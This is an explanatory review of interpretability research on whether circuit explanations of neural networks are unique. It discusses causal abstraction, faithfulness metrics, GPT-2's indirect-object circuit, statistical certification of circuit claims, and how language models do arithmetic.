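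The implications for language models are less clear, because they are much larger but also learn many tasks at once. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic gates together, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to four, and then stopped changing significantly. Learning many tasks might also reduce the number of explanations in larger models if their parts are used more heavily. However, a network they trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s had 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers alone, which contain only a handful of neurons.

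Méloux and colleagues consider several ways to narrow down competing explanations. Choosing the sparsest circuit did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to dismiss an alternative. They see more promise in a stricter use of causal abstraction, where an explanation must account for all of the network's internal states and researchers must show causally that the parts it leaves out do not matter. The completeness test of Wang and colleagues is similar. Researchers could also require several independent kinds of evidence, or give up on uniqueness and ask only that an explanation predict and control the behaviour. Physicists already accept something like this, since the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions.

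### Alignment with unrestricted maps

The exclusive-or search matched each variable to particular neurons. Larger networks often spread a variable over many neurons, so researchers commonly use distributed alignment search. This method trains a rotation of a layer's activations, swaps some of the rotated coordinates between two inputs, and rotates back. Rotations are linear, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require linearity.

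Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that the test becomes empty without that restriction. If the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm that solves a task aligns perfectly with every network that solves it, provided that five conditions hold:

- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text and digital images.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
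- In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The condition that activations are always distinct lets a wrong algorithm pass. If a network computes exclusive-or exactly by the or/and method, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) give identical activations, and the patch described earlier rules out the "without" method. Now suppose that the "or" unit is 1 on the input (1, 0) and 1.001 on (0, 1), and that the difference has no effect on later layers. A flexible map can read "a without b" from this difference. When the researcher patches that variable from 1 to 0, the "without" method predicts an output of 0. The map can translate the patched state into activations close to those for (0, 0), and the network then outputs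 0. The "without" method passes, although the network never uses the difference between 1 and 1.001.

Sutter and colleagues argue that real networks roughly meet this condition. They prove that transformers with random starting weights almost surely meet it, if one ignores rounding.

Their experiments show that training can find such maps. They used the name-prediction task, in which a model completes a sentence such as "Ann and Bob went to the shop. Bob gave a drink to" with "Ann". The candidate algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. As a null control, they tested Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task. A non-linear map reached perfect interchange intervention accuracy at every size they tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. A perfect score from such a map on a trained model is therefore no evidence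 for the algorithm. The theorem does not cover this result, because it applies only to networks that solve the task.

Claims about where a network holds its variables are just as fragile. On another task, a small network judged whether two pairs of vectors were alike, meaning that the vectors matched in both pairs or in neither. With linear maps, alignment with the natural algorithm was much worse in the third layer than in the earlier layers, which would normally suggest where the network holds the variables. With non-linear maps, the alignment was nearly perfect in every layer. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes a related theoretical point, that exact agreement under interventions does not determine where the network represents each variable.

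The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists. An algorithm that copies the first vector stayed near 50% with every kind of map, and Sutter and colleagues attribute this to a map that was too small.

### Limits on the map

The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps, to which the theorem does not apply. Sun and Toneva's definition of a representation allows only linear maps of bounded size. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly, which gives some support for the restriction. However, small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do use non-linear representations.

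Part of this disagreement is about terminology. Sutter and colleagues cite language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle as an example of non-linear encoding. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* treats such findings as multidimensional linear features. Linear maps are enough on the second reading, because a rotation can isolate the plane that contains the circle.

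The linear results on name prediction were also more sensible. As the 410-million-parameter model trained, the linear map's accuracy roughly followed the model's own, while an eight-layer non-linear map scored almost perfectly even before the model began to learn the task. But the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model, so it may have learned part of the task itself. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear account, but say they have no formal argument for this intuition. They recommend linear maps where there is reason to expect linear features, and otherwise see no principled way to trade a map's accuracy against its complexity.

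Testing whether the map generalises is a more practical safeguard. The non-linear maps worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed on names that had not appeared in training, as one would expect if they had memorised names instead of finding a variable that tracks their order. Holding out whole names is therefore a stricter test than holding out sentences, and it doesn't require deciding whether the map should be linear.

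### Ranking circuits of equal size

Researchers can also start from a network whose mechanism they already know. Tracr (Lindner and colleagues, 2023) compiles a program into a transformer, so the program is the correct explanation. InterpBench (2024) is a set of semi-synthetic transformers, each supplied with the circuit that performs its task. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used ten InterpBench tasks to test whether faithfulness scores can be used to identify the better of two circuits. It also used four tasks for which other researchers had published circuits in pretrained language models: name prediction, Greater-Than (completing a range of years with a later year), Python documentation and acronyms.

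From each built-in or published circuit, they made altered versions by replacing anywhere from one component to 75% of the components with others from the same network. Every altered circuit had the same size as the original, so a larger circuit could not win simply by including more. They then measured two things:

- **Faithfulness:** how closely the circuit's output probabilities match the full model's on 100 prompts, with the rest of the network ablated by resampling, mean or zero ablation.
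- **Held-out behaviour:** how often the circuit gives the full model's answer on 100 other prompts, always under resampling. For Greater-Than, they counted valid completions instead.

A pair of circuits is misranked if the one with the higher faithfulness does worse on held-out behaviour. The table shows the share of misranked pairs for three of the fourteen tasks.

| Task | Circuits compared | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
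|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name prediction | Published and altered | 4.4% | 33.9% | 3.9% |
| Name prediction | Two altered | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Greater-Than | Published and altered | 1.7% | 1.7% | 55.6% |
| Greater-Than | Two altered | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| InterpBench task 93 | Built-in and altered | 1.1% | 0% | 71.7% |
| InterpBench task 93 | Two altered | 1.2% | 1.9% | 70.1% |

In comparisons with the published name-prediction circuit, mean ablation misranked 33.9% of pairs and zero ablation 3.9%. On Greater-Than, zero ablation misranked more than half the pairs and mean ablation hardly any. A researcher who chose the ablation method that worked well on one of these tasks would choose badly for the other.

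The errors on InterpBench task 93 are the most serious. The built-in circuit gave the model's answer 99.89% of the time, and the two circuits in each misranked pair differed on this measure by an average of 61 percentage points. No circuit can beat the built-in circuit by more than 0.11 points, so nearly all of that gap comes from pairs in which zero ablation scored an altered circuit above the built-in one.

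Geng and colleagues also found misranking among the circuits produced by four automated circuit-finding methods, which they ran 30 times on each task. On the language-model tasks, resampling misranked between 13.2% and 24.4% of pairs of circuits from the same method. These errors reduced held-out behaviour by less than 2 percentage points on average, and some may be near-ties that 100 test prompts are too few to separate. Replacing output probabilities with the logit difference or the probability difference barely changed the overall misranking rate.

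### Why the worse circuit can win

Geng and colleagues attribute misranking to the ablation itself, which alters the inputs to the parts that remain. A circuit can therefore score well because it tolerates those inputs, even if it reproduces the model less well. This is a more general version of the spoofing that Li and Janson described.

To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs and restored the intact model's values on some of the ablated connections, trying up to 50 sets of connections per pair. In 96 pairs, at least one set corrected the ranking both on the prompts used for the search and on held-out prompts. In 60 of those pairs, restoring connections into about 5% of the eligible components was enough. These small restorations are more informative, since restoring most of the network brings both circuits close to the full model anyway. How much evidence they provide still depends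 on how easily the same search would flip pairs that were ranked correctly.

The measure of held-out behaviour is limited because it also relies on ablation, so misrankings under mean or zero ablation partly reflect disagreement between those methods and resampling. Under resampling, the scores did fairly well on InterpBench. They misranked at most 9.3% of comparisons between a built-in circuit and an altered one, and the average loss per error was at most 0.34 points on any task.

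Matching the model's answers does not identify the mechanism either. EAP-IG, one of the automated methods, estimates the effect of each connection from gradients. On all ten InterpBench tasks, the circuits it found matched the model's answers at least as often, on average, as the circuit that the network's makers had built in. On one task the figures were 99.79% and 97.33%. The circuits EAP-IG found may share many connections with the built-in one, but a researcher who selected circuits by how well they matched the model on held-out inputs would often pass over the built-in circuit.

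### Overlap produced by a tie-break

Sheng and Fu (2026) show in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* that claims that two networks share a circuit also depend on what researchers extract from each network and how they compare it. They trained transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. They generated the proofs from fixed rules, so they knew the structure of every task, but not the mechanism each network learned.

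Researchers compared an ordinary network with one that had 75% of its weights held at zero. Each network has 1,024 attention heads. For each circuit, they listed the ten heads with the most connections in each network, then divided the number of heads on both lists by the number on at least one. The average overlap was 0.67, which is the score when two lists share eight heads.

Many heads had equal scores, however, and the program broke ties by the heads' order in the network, so it tended to pick the same head numbers in both networks. This tie-break produced almost all of the apparent evidence for universality. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.03. A separate scoring method that produced no ties gave an overlap of 0.006, and heads chosen at random would give 0.005.

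A high overlap can be misleading even without ties. In one experiment, extracting a circuit twice from the same network gave two groups of connections that overlapped by 0.78 to 0.80, only slightly more than the 0.75 to 0.77 scored by a random baseline matched for size. The overlap is therefore weak evidence that the method is reliable.

Sheng and Fu extracted three kinds of circuit, from a small core to a wider graph, and varied how they extracted each kind. For each kind, the same training histories led to larger circuits whichever variant of the extraction method they used. They caution that the variants may still have recovered different components.

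They also tested a more limited claim by intervening on the sparse network. The circuit for a proof that combines several rules contained components absent from the circuits for the separate rules. Removing these components reduced accuracy on the combined proofs from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94.0%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the single-rule proofs stayed at 99.5% or higher. This is good evidence that the extra components matter for combining rules, even if the extracted circuit is not the only one.

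### Using a criterion without an answer key

A criterion's failures on a testbed are easier to generalise to language models than its successes. There is no obvious reason for a criterion that accepts thousands of explanations of six neurons, or accepts an algorithm as an explanation of random weights, to become selective in a larger network. Méloux and colleagues argue that the burden of proof is on anyone who thinks the problem disappears with scale.

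A low error rate on a testbed may not hold elsewhere. For circuits found by automated methods, Geng and colleagues' overall misranking rate under resampling was 8.7% on InterpBench and 18.0% on the language-model tasks. Under zero ablation, the rates were 28.9% and 41.2%. Someone studying a new behaviour also does not know whether it resembles name prediction, where mean ablation did badly, or Greater-Than, where zero ablation did badly. They cannot find out by comparing candidates with the true circuit, because the true circuit is what the study is meant to find.

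Several of the checks in these studies work even when the true mechanism is unknown. Sutter and colleagues needed only random weights and unfamiliar names to expose the flexible maps, and Sheng and Fu needed only a random tie-break and a chance baseline. Researchers can also rank two circuits under several ablation methods. If the order changes, a single score is not enough to prefer either circuit. Different methods may still favour the same wrong circuit, but researchers can run this check on any language model whose activations they can edit.

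## Indirect object identification: competing circuits in GPT-2 small

Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small predicts "Mary". Researchers call this name-prediction task from the earlier sections indirect object identification, because Mary is the indirect object, the person who receives the drink. Wang and colleagues published a circuit for it in 2022, and many later arguments about whether circuits in language models are unique and how to test them start from that circuit.

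### The 2022 circuit

Wang and colleagues built their sentences from 15 templates, filled with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The average difference was 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1 between the two names. The right name's probability averaged 49%, since other words can also follow "to".

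A simple procedure solves the task: list the names so far (Mary, John, John), discard any that appear twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claim that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads carry out this procedure. They sort the heads into seven classes:

| Class of heads | Where they act | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate Token | Second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal that the name is a repeat |
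| Previous Token | Word after the first "John" | Copy information about "John" one place forward |
| Induction | Second "John" | Use that copied information to produce the same signal by another route |
| S-Inhibition | Last word | Pick up the signal and turn the Name Movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name Mover | Last word | Attend to the remaining name and raise its logit |
| Negative Name Mover | Last word | Attend to the names but lower their logits |
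| Backup Name Mover | Last word | Copy the name if the Name Movers are removed |

Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the output with a method they call path patching. Path patching changes only what a head sends directly to a chosen target, without passing through other heads, whereas ordinary activation patching changes everything downstream of the head. They took the replacement values from sentences with three unrelated names, which have no repeated name to detect. Patching head 6 of layer 9 (written 9.6), head 9.9 and head 10.0 greatly reduced the logit difference, and they called these the Name Movers. Patching 10.7 and 11.10 increased it, and they called these the Negative Name Movers. They speculate that the negative heads hedge the model's predictions, so that it is less confident when it is wrong.

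They then tested whether the Name Movers copy names. On average, these heads placed 59% of their attention on the right name, and the more attention a head placed on a name, the more it raised that name's logit (a correlation above 0.81). They also passed names through each head's weights alone. For all three Name Movers, the input name was among the five highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. These tests give evidence about what the heads compute, which patching alone does not provide.

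The circuit leaves out the MLPs. Wang and colleagues kept them intact in all these experiments, after finding that the model still did the task well when they removed any one MLP except the first layer's. But when they removed every MLP after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task. The 26 heads therefore depend on computations that the explanation does not describe.

### Backup heads and the three tests

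When researchers remove the Name Movers, the Backup Name Movers take over the copying, which is why that ablation did so little damage in the earlier example. The ablation revealed a mechanism that the intact model hardly uses, and it made the Name Movers look less important than path patching had shown them to be.

Wang and colleagues tested their circuit for faithfulness, completeness and minimality. A circuit with only the ordinary Name Movers can be faithful but incomplete, like the circuit with one of the two redundant units described earlier. Adding the Backup Name Movers fixes this, but the circuit then also describes what the model does after damage. The final circuit did much better than a simpler circuit that was also faithful, but still failed the hardest versions of the tests.

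### One circuit, many faithfulness scores

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that a researcher makes when ablating part of a transformer to test a circuit:

- the units of the circuit, such as whole heads, neurons or learned features
- whether to ablate components, single connections or entire paths from input to output
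- the replacement value: zero, a mean, random noise or the value on another input
- whether to ablate at every token or only at chosen ones
- whether to damage a run on the original prompt or repair a run on an altered one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

The options they list give 384 combinations, though some make no sense together. They compared the methods of seven earlier papers on language models and found that no two matched on all six choices.

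For name prediction, the faithfulness score is the percentage of the full model's logit difference that remains after ablation. If the full model's difference is 3.56 and the circuit's is 2.67, the score is 75%. The score can exceed 100% because an ablation that weakens the Negative Name Movers raises the logit difference, so a higher score does not always mean a closer match to the model.

Wang and colleagues specified their circuit as a set of connections between heads, but tested it by ablating whole heads outside it. Miller and colleagues point out that ablating heads is a different test from ablating connections. With only the outside heads ablated, two heads inside the circuit can still exchange information over a connection that the circuit leaves out. Ablating the omitted connections individually prevents this.

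A circuit's score can depend heavily on how it is tested. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* scored one small set of connections in two ways, using Pythia models on a copying task. With only those connections intact, accuracy ranged from 0.12 to 0.62 across models. With every outgoing connection of the same components intact, it ranged from 0.51 to 0.99. In the largest model, the more permissive test raised the score by 85 percentage points.

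The replacement value mattered about as much. In the 410-million-parameter model, adding some further connections to that set raised accuracy by 45 percentage points under resampling, 36 under mean ablation and 0.1 under zero ablation. The researchers had extracted the circuits using resampling, and under zero ablation the circuits of the three largest models performed near chance.

The choice of sentences used to compute the mean can also change what a mean ablation tests. Wang and colleagues averaged activations over sentences with three unrelated names, because every ordinary test sentence repeats a name. An average over ordinary sentences would have kept the information that some name is repeated, so a circuit without the Duplicate Token heads could still have received that information from the averaged activations.

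Miller and colleagues conclude that a faithfulness score depends on the researchers' methods as well as the circuit. Scores for rival circuits are therefore comparable only if the circuits were tested the same way, and Geng and colleagues found that even then the less accurate circuit can score higher. Miller and colleagues argue that each ablation method defines a somewhat different task for the circuit, so a claim about a circuit should specify the task. They do not recommend any one method as correct.

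### Every subset of fourteen heads

Most circuit searches examine only a small fraction of the possible circuits. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) limited the search so that they could test every candidate. (They are a different team from the He and colleagues who studied modular addition.) They took the 14 heads of GPT-2 small with the largest individual effects on name prediction and tested all 16,384 subsets on the same 2,048 pairs of prompts.

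The two prompts in a pair differ only in which name is repeated, so the correct answer is "Mary" after "John gave a drink to" and "John" after "Mary gave a drink to". At the last token, the team replaced the outputs of a subset of heads with those heads' outputs on the other prompt. The swap succeeded if the model then preferred the other prompt's answer. They defined circuit size as the number of heads in the smallest subset whose success rate is above a threshold, usually 90%.

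They did the same for five other models with GPT-2 small's architecture, which an earlier project had trained from scratch with one recipe and five different seeds. All six models gave the right name at least 98.9% of the time. The results for the swaps were:

| Model | Best single head | Best pair | Best three | Size at 90% | Size at 95% | Smallest set at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 7.2% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 3 | 4 | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 |
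| Seed 21 | 42.3% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 | 8.4, 10.10 |
| Seed 49 | 37.5% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 2 | 3 | 8.0, 10.7 |
| Seed 81 | 47.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 2 | 2 | 8.7, 10.5 |
| Seed 343 | 31.4% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 2 | 3 | 8.6, 10.0 |
| Seed 777 | 29.0% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 | 8.7, 9.0 |

The team also tested each of the 144 heads individually and every pair of them, so the sizes at 90% are exact for these prompts. In each of the five retrained models, only one of the 10,296 pairs passed. Each of these models therefore has a unique smallest set of heads that can switch the answer at this threshold, so non-identifiability is not inevitable.

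But that answer depends heavily on the threshold. At 91%, GPT-2 small would need a fourth head from the 14, and seeds 49 and 343 would each need a third. Circuit size also changed during training. At a 95% threshold, one model's circuit grew from two heads to three and shrank back to two over the second half of training, while its accuracy on the task barely changed.

The three heads are compatible with the 26 that Wang and colleagues found, because the two tests have different requirements. Wang and colleagues ablated everything outside the circuit, so the circuit had to include the heads that detect the repeated name as well as those that copy the other one. The swap test leaves the rest of the model working, and a set of heads passes if its outputs determine which name the model chooses.

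The two results partly support each other. The three heads are in layers 7 and 8, just before the Name Movers in layers 9 and 10, and the swap acts at the last token, where the S-Inhibition heads act. If the three heads steer the Name Movers away from the repeated name, replacing their outputs with those from a prompt that repeats the other name should switch the answer. It did for 90.5% of pairs. However, any other account in which these heads carry the identity of the repeated name would predict the same result.

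Unlike in GPT-2 small, the smallest set of heads in each retrained model includes one in layer 8 and one in layer 9 or 10. This could mean that both steering and copying heads are needed to switch the answer, but the experiment measured only success rates, not what each head computes. The contrast with GPT-2 small also can't be attributed to the seed alone, since OpenAI trained the original with a different recipe. The evidence for an effect of the seed is the variation among the five retrained models, which need two or three heads at 95%.

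### Thirty networks that compute parity

The same study has a simpler comparison in which only the seed varies. He and colleagues trained 30 recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time and carry information forward in hidden units. Each network had six hidden units and learned to output whether it had read an odd or even number of 1s so far in a string of 0s and 1s. All 30 were perfectly accurate.

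To find the units that carried the answer, the team let a network read three digits, replaced some of its units' values with those from a different set of three digits, and then had it read three more. The swap succeeded if the final answer matched the second set followed by the last three digits. There are 512 such combinations, so the team computed every success rate exactly. At a 90% threshold, the smallest successful set had two units in ten networks, three units in nineteen and four units in one.

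He and colleagues describe this as the same behaviour with different mechanisms. Their evidence is too weak to conclude that the algorithms differ, because networks can carry out one algorithm with different numbers of units, as networks trained under different learning rules appeared to do on modular addition. The experiment does show that an explanation that specifies particular units, or even how many there are, may not apply to another network trained in the same way.

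### What a finite experiment can certify

In larger systems, researchers have to estimate success rates from a sample of prompts. He et al. worked out how many interventions are needed to support a claim based on such estimates. They call a procedure a certificate if its probability of asserting a false claim is at most a set limit, such as 5%, whatever the network's true mechanism and however long the experiment runs.

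The main result is that the number of interventions needed to certify a claim depends on how easily the data can distinguish the true mechanism from the nearest one that would make the claim false. This is measured as an information distance per intervention, D. If D is zero, no amount of data can certify the claim. If D is positive, any method that is sure to eventually certify the claim needs at least log(1/α)/D interventions on average, where α is the permitted error rate and log is the natural logarithm.

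D can be zero when only behaviour is measured. He and colleagues built a recurrent network and a chain without feedback whose outputs follow identical probabilities for every input at a chosen delay, so input–output tests at that delay cannot distinguish them. In their analysis, recording one interior unit was enough to reach odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials. This is the statistical version of the earlier exclusive-or example, in which only the intermediate values distinguished the two methods.

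For a claim like "some set of at most three heads succeeds more than 90% of the time", D depends on the gap between the best set's success rate and 90%. In GPT-2 small, the best three heads succeed on 90.5% of pairs, so the formula gives a minimum of roughly 20,000 interventions at a 5% error rate. For seed 81, whose best pair of heads succeeds on 97.5%, the minimum is about 70. The team's certificate needed a median of 93,916 interventions for GPT-2 small and 391 for seed 81. Halving a small gap roughly quadruples the number of interventions needed.

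The usual method is to estimate each candidate's success rate on one batch of prompts and report any that meet a threshold. With hundreds of candidates, some are likely to pass by luck. He et al. set the threshold half a percentage point above the best candidate's true rate, so any claim that a candidate met it was false. The usual method accepted a false claim 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% with 2,000. Their certificate accepted none in 3,600 attempts.

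Showing that a circuit is the smallest possible takes many more interventions than showing that it is sufficient, because it requires ruling out every smaller set. The team tested both kinds of claim on seven larger language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. They certified 220 of 223 sufficiency claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. Ruling out all pairs of heads took between 100,000 and 300,000 interventions per model, so they could determine the exact circuit size at the 90% threshold in only six of 16 model-task combinations. To recall a country's capital, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model needed exactly two heads, while the 0.5- and 3-billion-parameter versions needed exactly three.

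The certificate shows only that swapping the outputs of certain heads switches the answer on prompts of a given type. It does not show what those heads compute, or that no other set of the same size would do as well. Formal tests of this kind deal with sampling error, but choosing the intervention is a separate problem.

### Neurons that matter without carrying the answer

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) shows how an intervention can mislead even when its effect is large and repeatable. Yavuz starts from a demonstration in which the interpretability company Goodfire removed 18 neurons from a language model answering a riddle about *The Lion King*. The model's answer changed from "Scar" to "Simba", while removing 18 random neurons had little effect. Yavuz asked how many neurons such a group needs and whether a different group could have the same effect.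 He studied smaller models, using his own groups of 12 neurons, and tested all 4,096 subsets of each group.

The first experiment used Qwen3-0.6B and questions about capital cities with two possible answers. Yavuz chose 12 neurons based on the effect of setting them to zero. Zeroing all 12 reduced the gap between the right and wrong answers' logits by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons barely changed it. The effects of individual neurons were almost perfectly additive. They also carried over to rephrased questions, and zeroing all 12 reduced the gap by 24% on ten new questions.

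Yet replacing the 12 neurons' values with those from other capital questions changed the gap by about 0%. The activations hardly varied between questions, typically differing from their average by 0.12 against a typical magnitude of 2.53. Zeroing the neurons did damage because the model relied on this nearly constant signal, but there was no sign that they carried information about a particular capital. They behaved like the unit in the earlier example that always outputs 5. The comparison with random neurons did not reveal this because it only tests whether the chosen neurons matter more than others, while resampling from other questions tests whether they hold information about the question.

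The two kinds of ablation sometimes agree. Yavuz's second experiment tested Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models on two-step questions, such as the riddle whose first step gives Simba and whose second gives Scar. For each question, he again used zero ablation to choose a group of neurons. In the Qwen model, resampling their activations from other questions did about as much damage as zeroing them, so these neurons did respond to the question's content.

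For the main test, Yavuz chose another 12 neurons for each question and replaced their values with those from running the model on the first-step question alone ("Who is the main character of *The Lion King*?"). The model then preferred the first step's answer in 10 of 11 questions for Qwen, 10 of 11 for Llama and 8 of 10 for Gemma. Replacing the values of random neurons never had this effect. Inserting values from an unrelated question also weakened the right answer considerably, so part of the effect is general disruption.

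The full group of 12 was rarely necessary. On the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that switched the preferred answer had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. Two subsets with no neurons in common could each switch the answer on 3 of 10 questions for Qwen, 7 of 10 for Llama and 7 of 8 for Gemma. Such alternatives were more common when the model was less confident, but Yavuz chose the confidence cut-off after seeing some of the results and treats the finding as exploratory. His exhaustive search covers only the 12 neurons he selected, so there may be alternatives elsewhere in the model.

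### When different circuits count as the same

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, from June, found that structurally different circuits for one task are interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity*, from August, found that they are not, and cites the June paper as the strongest objection to its own design.

| | *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* | *Explanation Multiplicity* |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Five Pythia models | GPT-2 small |
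| Main task | Copying a sequence of tokens | Name prediction |
| What varied | How common the input tokens are | Seven choices in the analysis |
| Circuits compared | 75 | 7,561, of which 3,218 were distinct |
| Main test of function | Run each circuit on the other conditions' inputs | Check whether two circuits get the same examples right |

In the June study, the model sees a short sequence of unrelated words, some distractors, and then the beginning of the sequence again, and must produce the next word. The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands, from rarer to more common, plus a mixture. For each condition they extracted three circuits with an automated method that deletes a connection whenever doing so changes the output by less than a threshold.

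For the largest model, two circuits from different bands shared on average 37% of the connections that appeared in either, and two from the same band shared only 39%. Repeating the extraction on new samples therefore changed the circuit almost as much as changing the kind of input did.

In functional tests, the circuits for different bands differed little. A circuit extracted from one sample of a band was as accurate, to within 2%, on another sample from the same band. Connections found for only one band helped the other bands 81% to 97% as much as they helped their own. The full circuits were more accurate than the connections common to all five conditions, and in all but the smallest model, the connections found in at least three conditions recovered at least 99% of that gain. However, in the largest model, circuits from rarer words were 92.1% accurate on common words, while those from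 common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this to the larger size of the circuits for rarer words.

They also checked that their method could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from a memorised table after another. By ablation, they confirmed that six of these transformers used different components for the two rules. Circuits for the two rules overlapped by only 21%, and the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. This positive control makes the failure to find differences between frequency bands more informative, although a small network trained on two artificial rules may separate them more cleanly than a language model would.

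The August study kept the inputs much more similar and instead varied seven choices in the analysis, including the ablation method, the altered sentences used for resampling, the faithfulness measure and the rule for choosing the circuit's size. Each option came from published code. A fixed program then turned every circuit into the kind of short statement a company might file with a regulator, giving where in the model the behaviour is located and how many components it involves.

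The statements differed for 73.2% of pairs of circuits. The most common statement, from 41.1% of the circuits, attributed the behaviour to many components centred on the early layers. The next most common, from 28.5%, attributed it to a few components in the late layers. Holding the faithfulness measure constant, the most influential of the seven choices, reduced the disagreement only to 59.4%.

Circuit size explains part of this disagreement. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections, and 18% of all pairs consisted of one of the smallest and one of the largest. Such a pair can share at most 0.1% of its connections, even if the small circuit lies entirely inside the large one. When the circuits were the same size and the statements left out size, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed about which layers mattered most. Random circuits of equal size disagreed more often (38.2%), so the extracted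 circuits contain some information about the model.

To test whether the circuits were interchangeable, the August study compared which examples each circuit got right. Two circuits agreed on 60.3% of examples, but circuits that are each right some of the time agree fairly often by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the largest possible agreement beyond chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Kappa was 0.015 here, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 59.7% agreement. *Explanation Multiplicity* concludes that the circuits are not functionally interchangeable.

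That conclusion is weak for the smallest circuits. A third of the circuits had only 10 of the model's 32,491 connections, and circuits that small were about 51% accurate, which is about chance for a choice between two names. Because they cannot do the task, they are not rival explanations of how the model does it. The circuits compared in the June study kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy, except in the smallest model.

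Kappa also stayed below 0.05 for the larger circuits, some of which were 95% accurate. This result is harder to dismiss, but it reflects only which few examples each circuit gets wrong. Two circuits could follow the same procedure and still fail on different examples because each lacks different supporting connections.

The June study's figures for individual examples do not show agreement beyond chance either. In all but the smallest model, its circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples. Their average accuracy was 88% to 96%, and two circuits that accurate would agree on 79% to 92% of examples even if their errors were unrelated. The two studies may therefore have found much the same pattern of errors. The June study's case for a shared computation rests instead on the transfer of connections between conditions, the common core and the positive control.

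The studies also varied different things, so both could be right about their own circuits. Changing the words while keeping one extraction method may produce interchangeable versions of one mechanism. Miller and colleagues argue that changing the ablation method, by contrast, can change what the circuit has to do. In the larger models, the June study's circuits performed near chance once zero ablation replaced resampling. Deciding between the two conclusions would require running the June study's transfer tests on the August circuits that perform the task well under the same ablation. A replication of the August study is registered for Pythia-160m, one of the models in the June study. It would remove the difference in model but not the differences in task and test.

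## Adding numbers: rival accounts of arithmetic in language models

Researchers trained the Clock and Pizza networks only on modular addition. A language model learns to add as a by-product of predicting text, and most of the sums in that text are ordinary ones, such as 36 + 59 = 95, that don't wrap around. If such a model also adds by rotating points around circles, then a mechanism found in a toy network can carry over to a large one. Three groups have published different accounts of how language models add two numbers. A fourth group studied questions such as "what month is six months after August?", where the sum does wrap around.

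### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue that language models don't use a single algorithm for arithmetic. In their account, many MLP neurons each respond to a simple pattern in the input and slightly raise the logits of the answers that fit it. The right answer ends up with the highest logit because these small increases add up to the most for it. They call this a "bag of heuristics".

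The team studied four models with 6 to 70 billion parameters (Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J) on prompts such as "226 - 68 =", covering all four basic operations. Activation patching showed that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLPs in the middle and late layers write the answer. In Llama3-8B, a linear classifier could read the answer at that position from about layer 16 onward.

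Suppose three neurons fire for 36 + 59. One responds to an even number plus an odd one and boosts odd answers, another responds to sums in the nineties and boosts 90 to 99, and the third responds to sums that are multiples of five and boosts multiples of five. The answer 95 gets all three boosts, while 85, 90 and 93 get two each. But a neuron that detects a sum in the nineties has already done part of the addition, and calling it a "heuristic" does not explain how.

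Nikankin and colleagues first kept only the circuit and replaced everything else with its average activation. The circuit's faithfulness averaged 0.96 over the four operations. Faithfulness here is the correct answer's logit as a share of the highest logit, so a high score does not guarantee that the correct answer comes first. About 200 neurons in each of 16 layers, roughly 1.5% of each layer, were enough for high faithfulness, which shows where the computation happens but not how it works.

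The team drew up a list of heuristic types from activation patterns. A program then labelled a neuron with a type if the prompts that activated the neuron overlapped enough with the prompts that type should cover. The program labelled 91% of the 3,200 important neurons for each operation. That share depends on the overlap threshold and on how broad the types are, and the team acknowledges that using human-defined categories is a limitation.

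Knocking out neurons gives stronger support. For each heuristic, the team set its neurons to zero and compared 100 prompts that matched the heuristic with 100 that did not. Accuracy on the matching prompts fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, more than on the others. The team also chose neurons for each prompt from several heuristics that applied to it. Removing these neurons reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number from heuristics that did not apply. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 applicable neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined.

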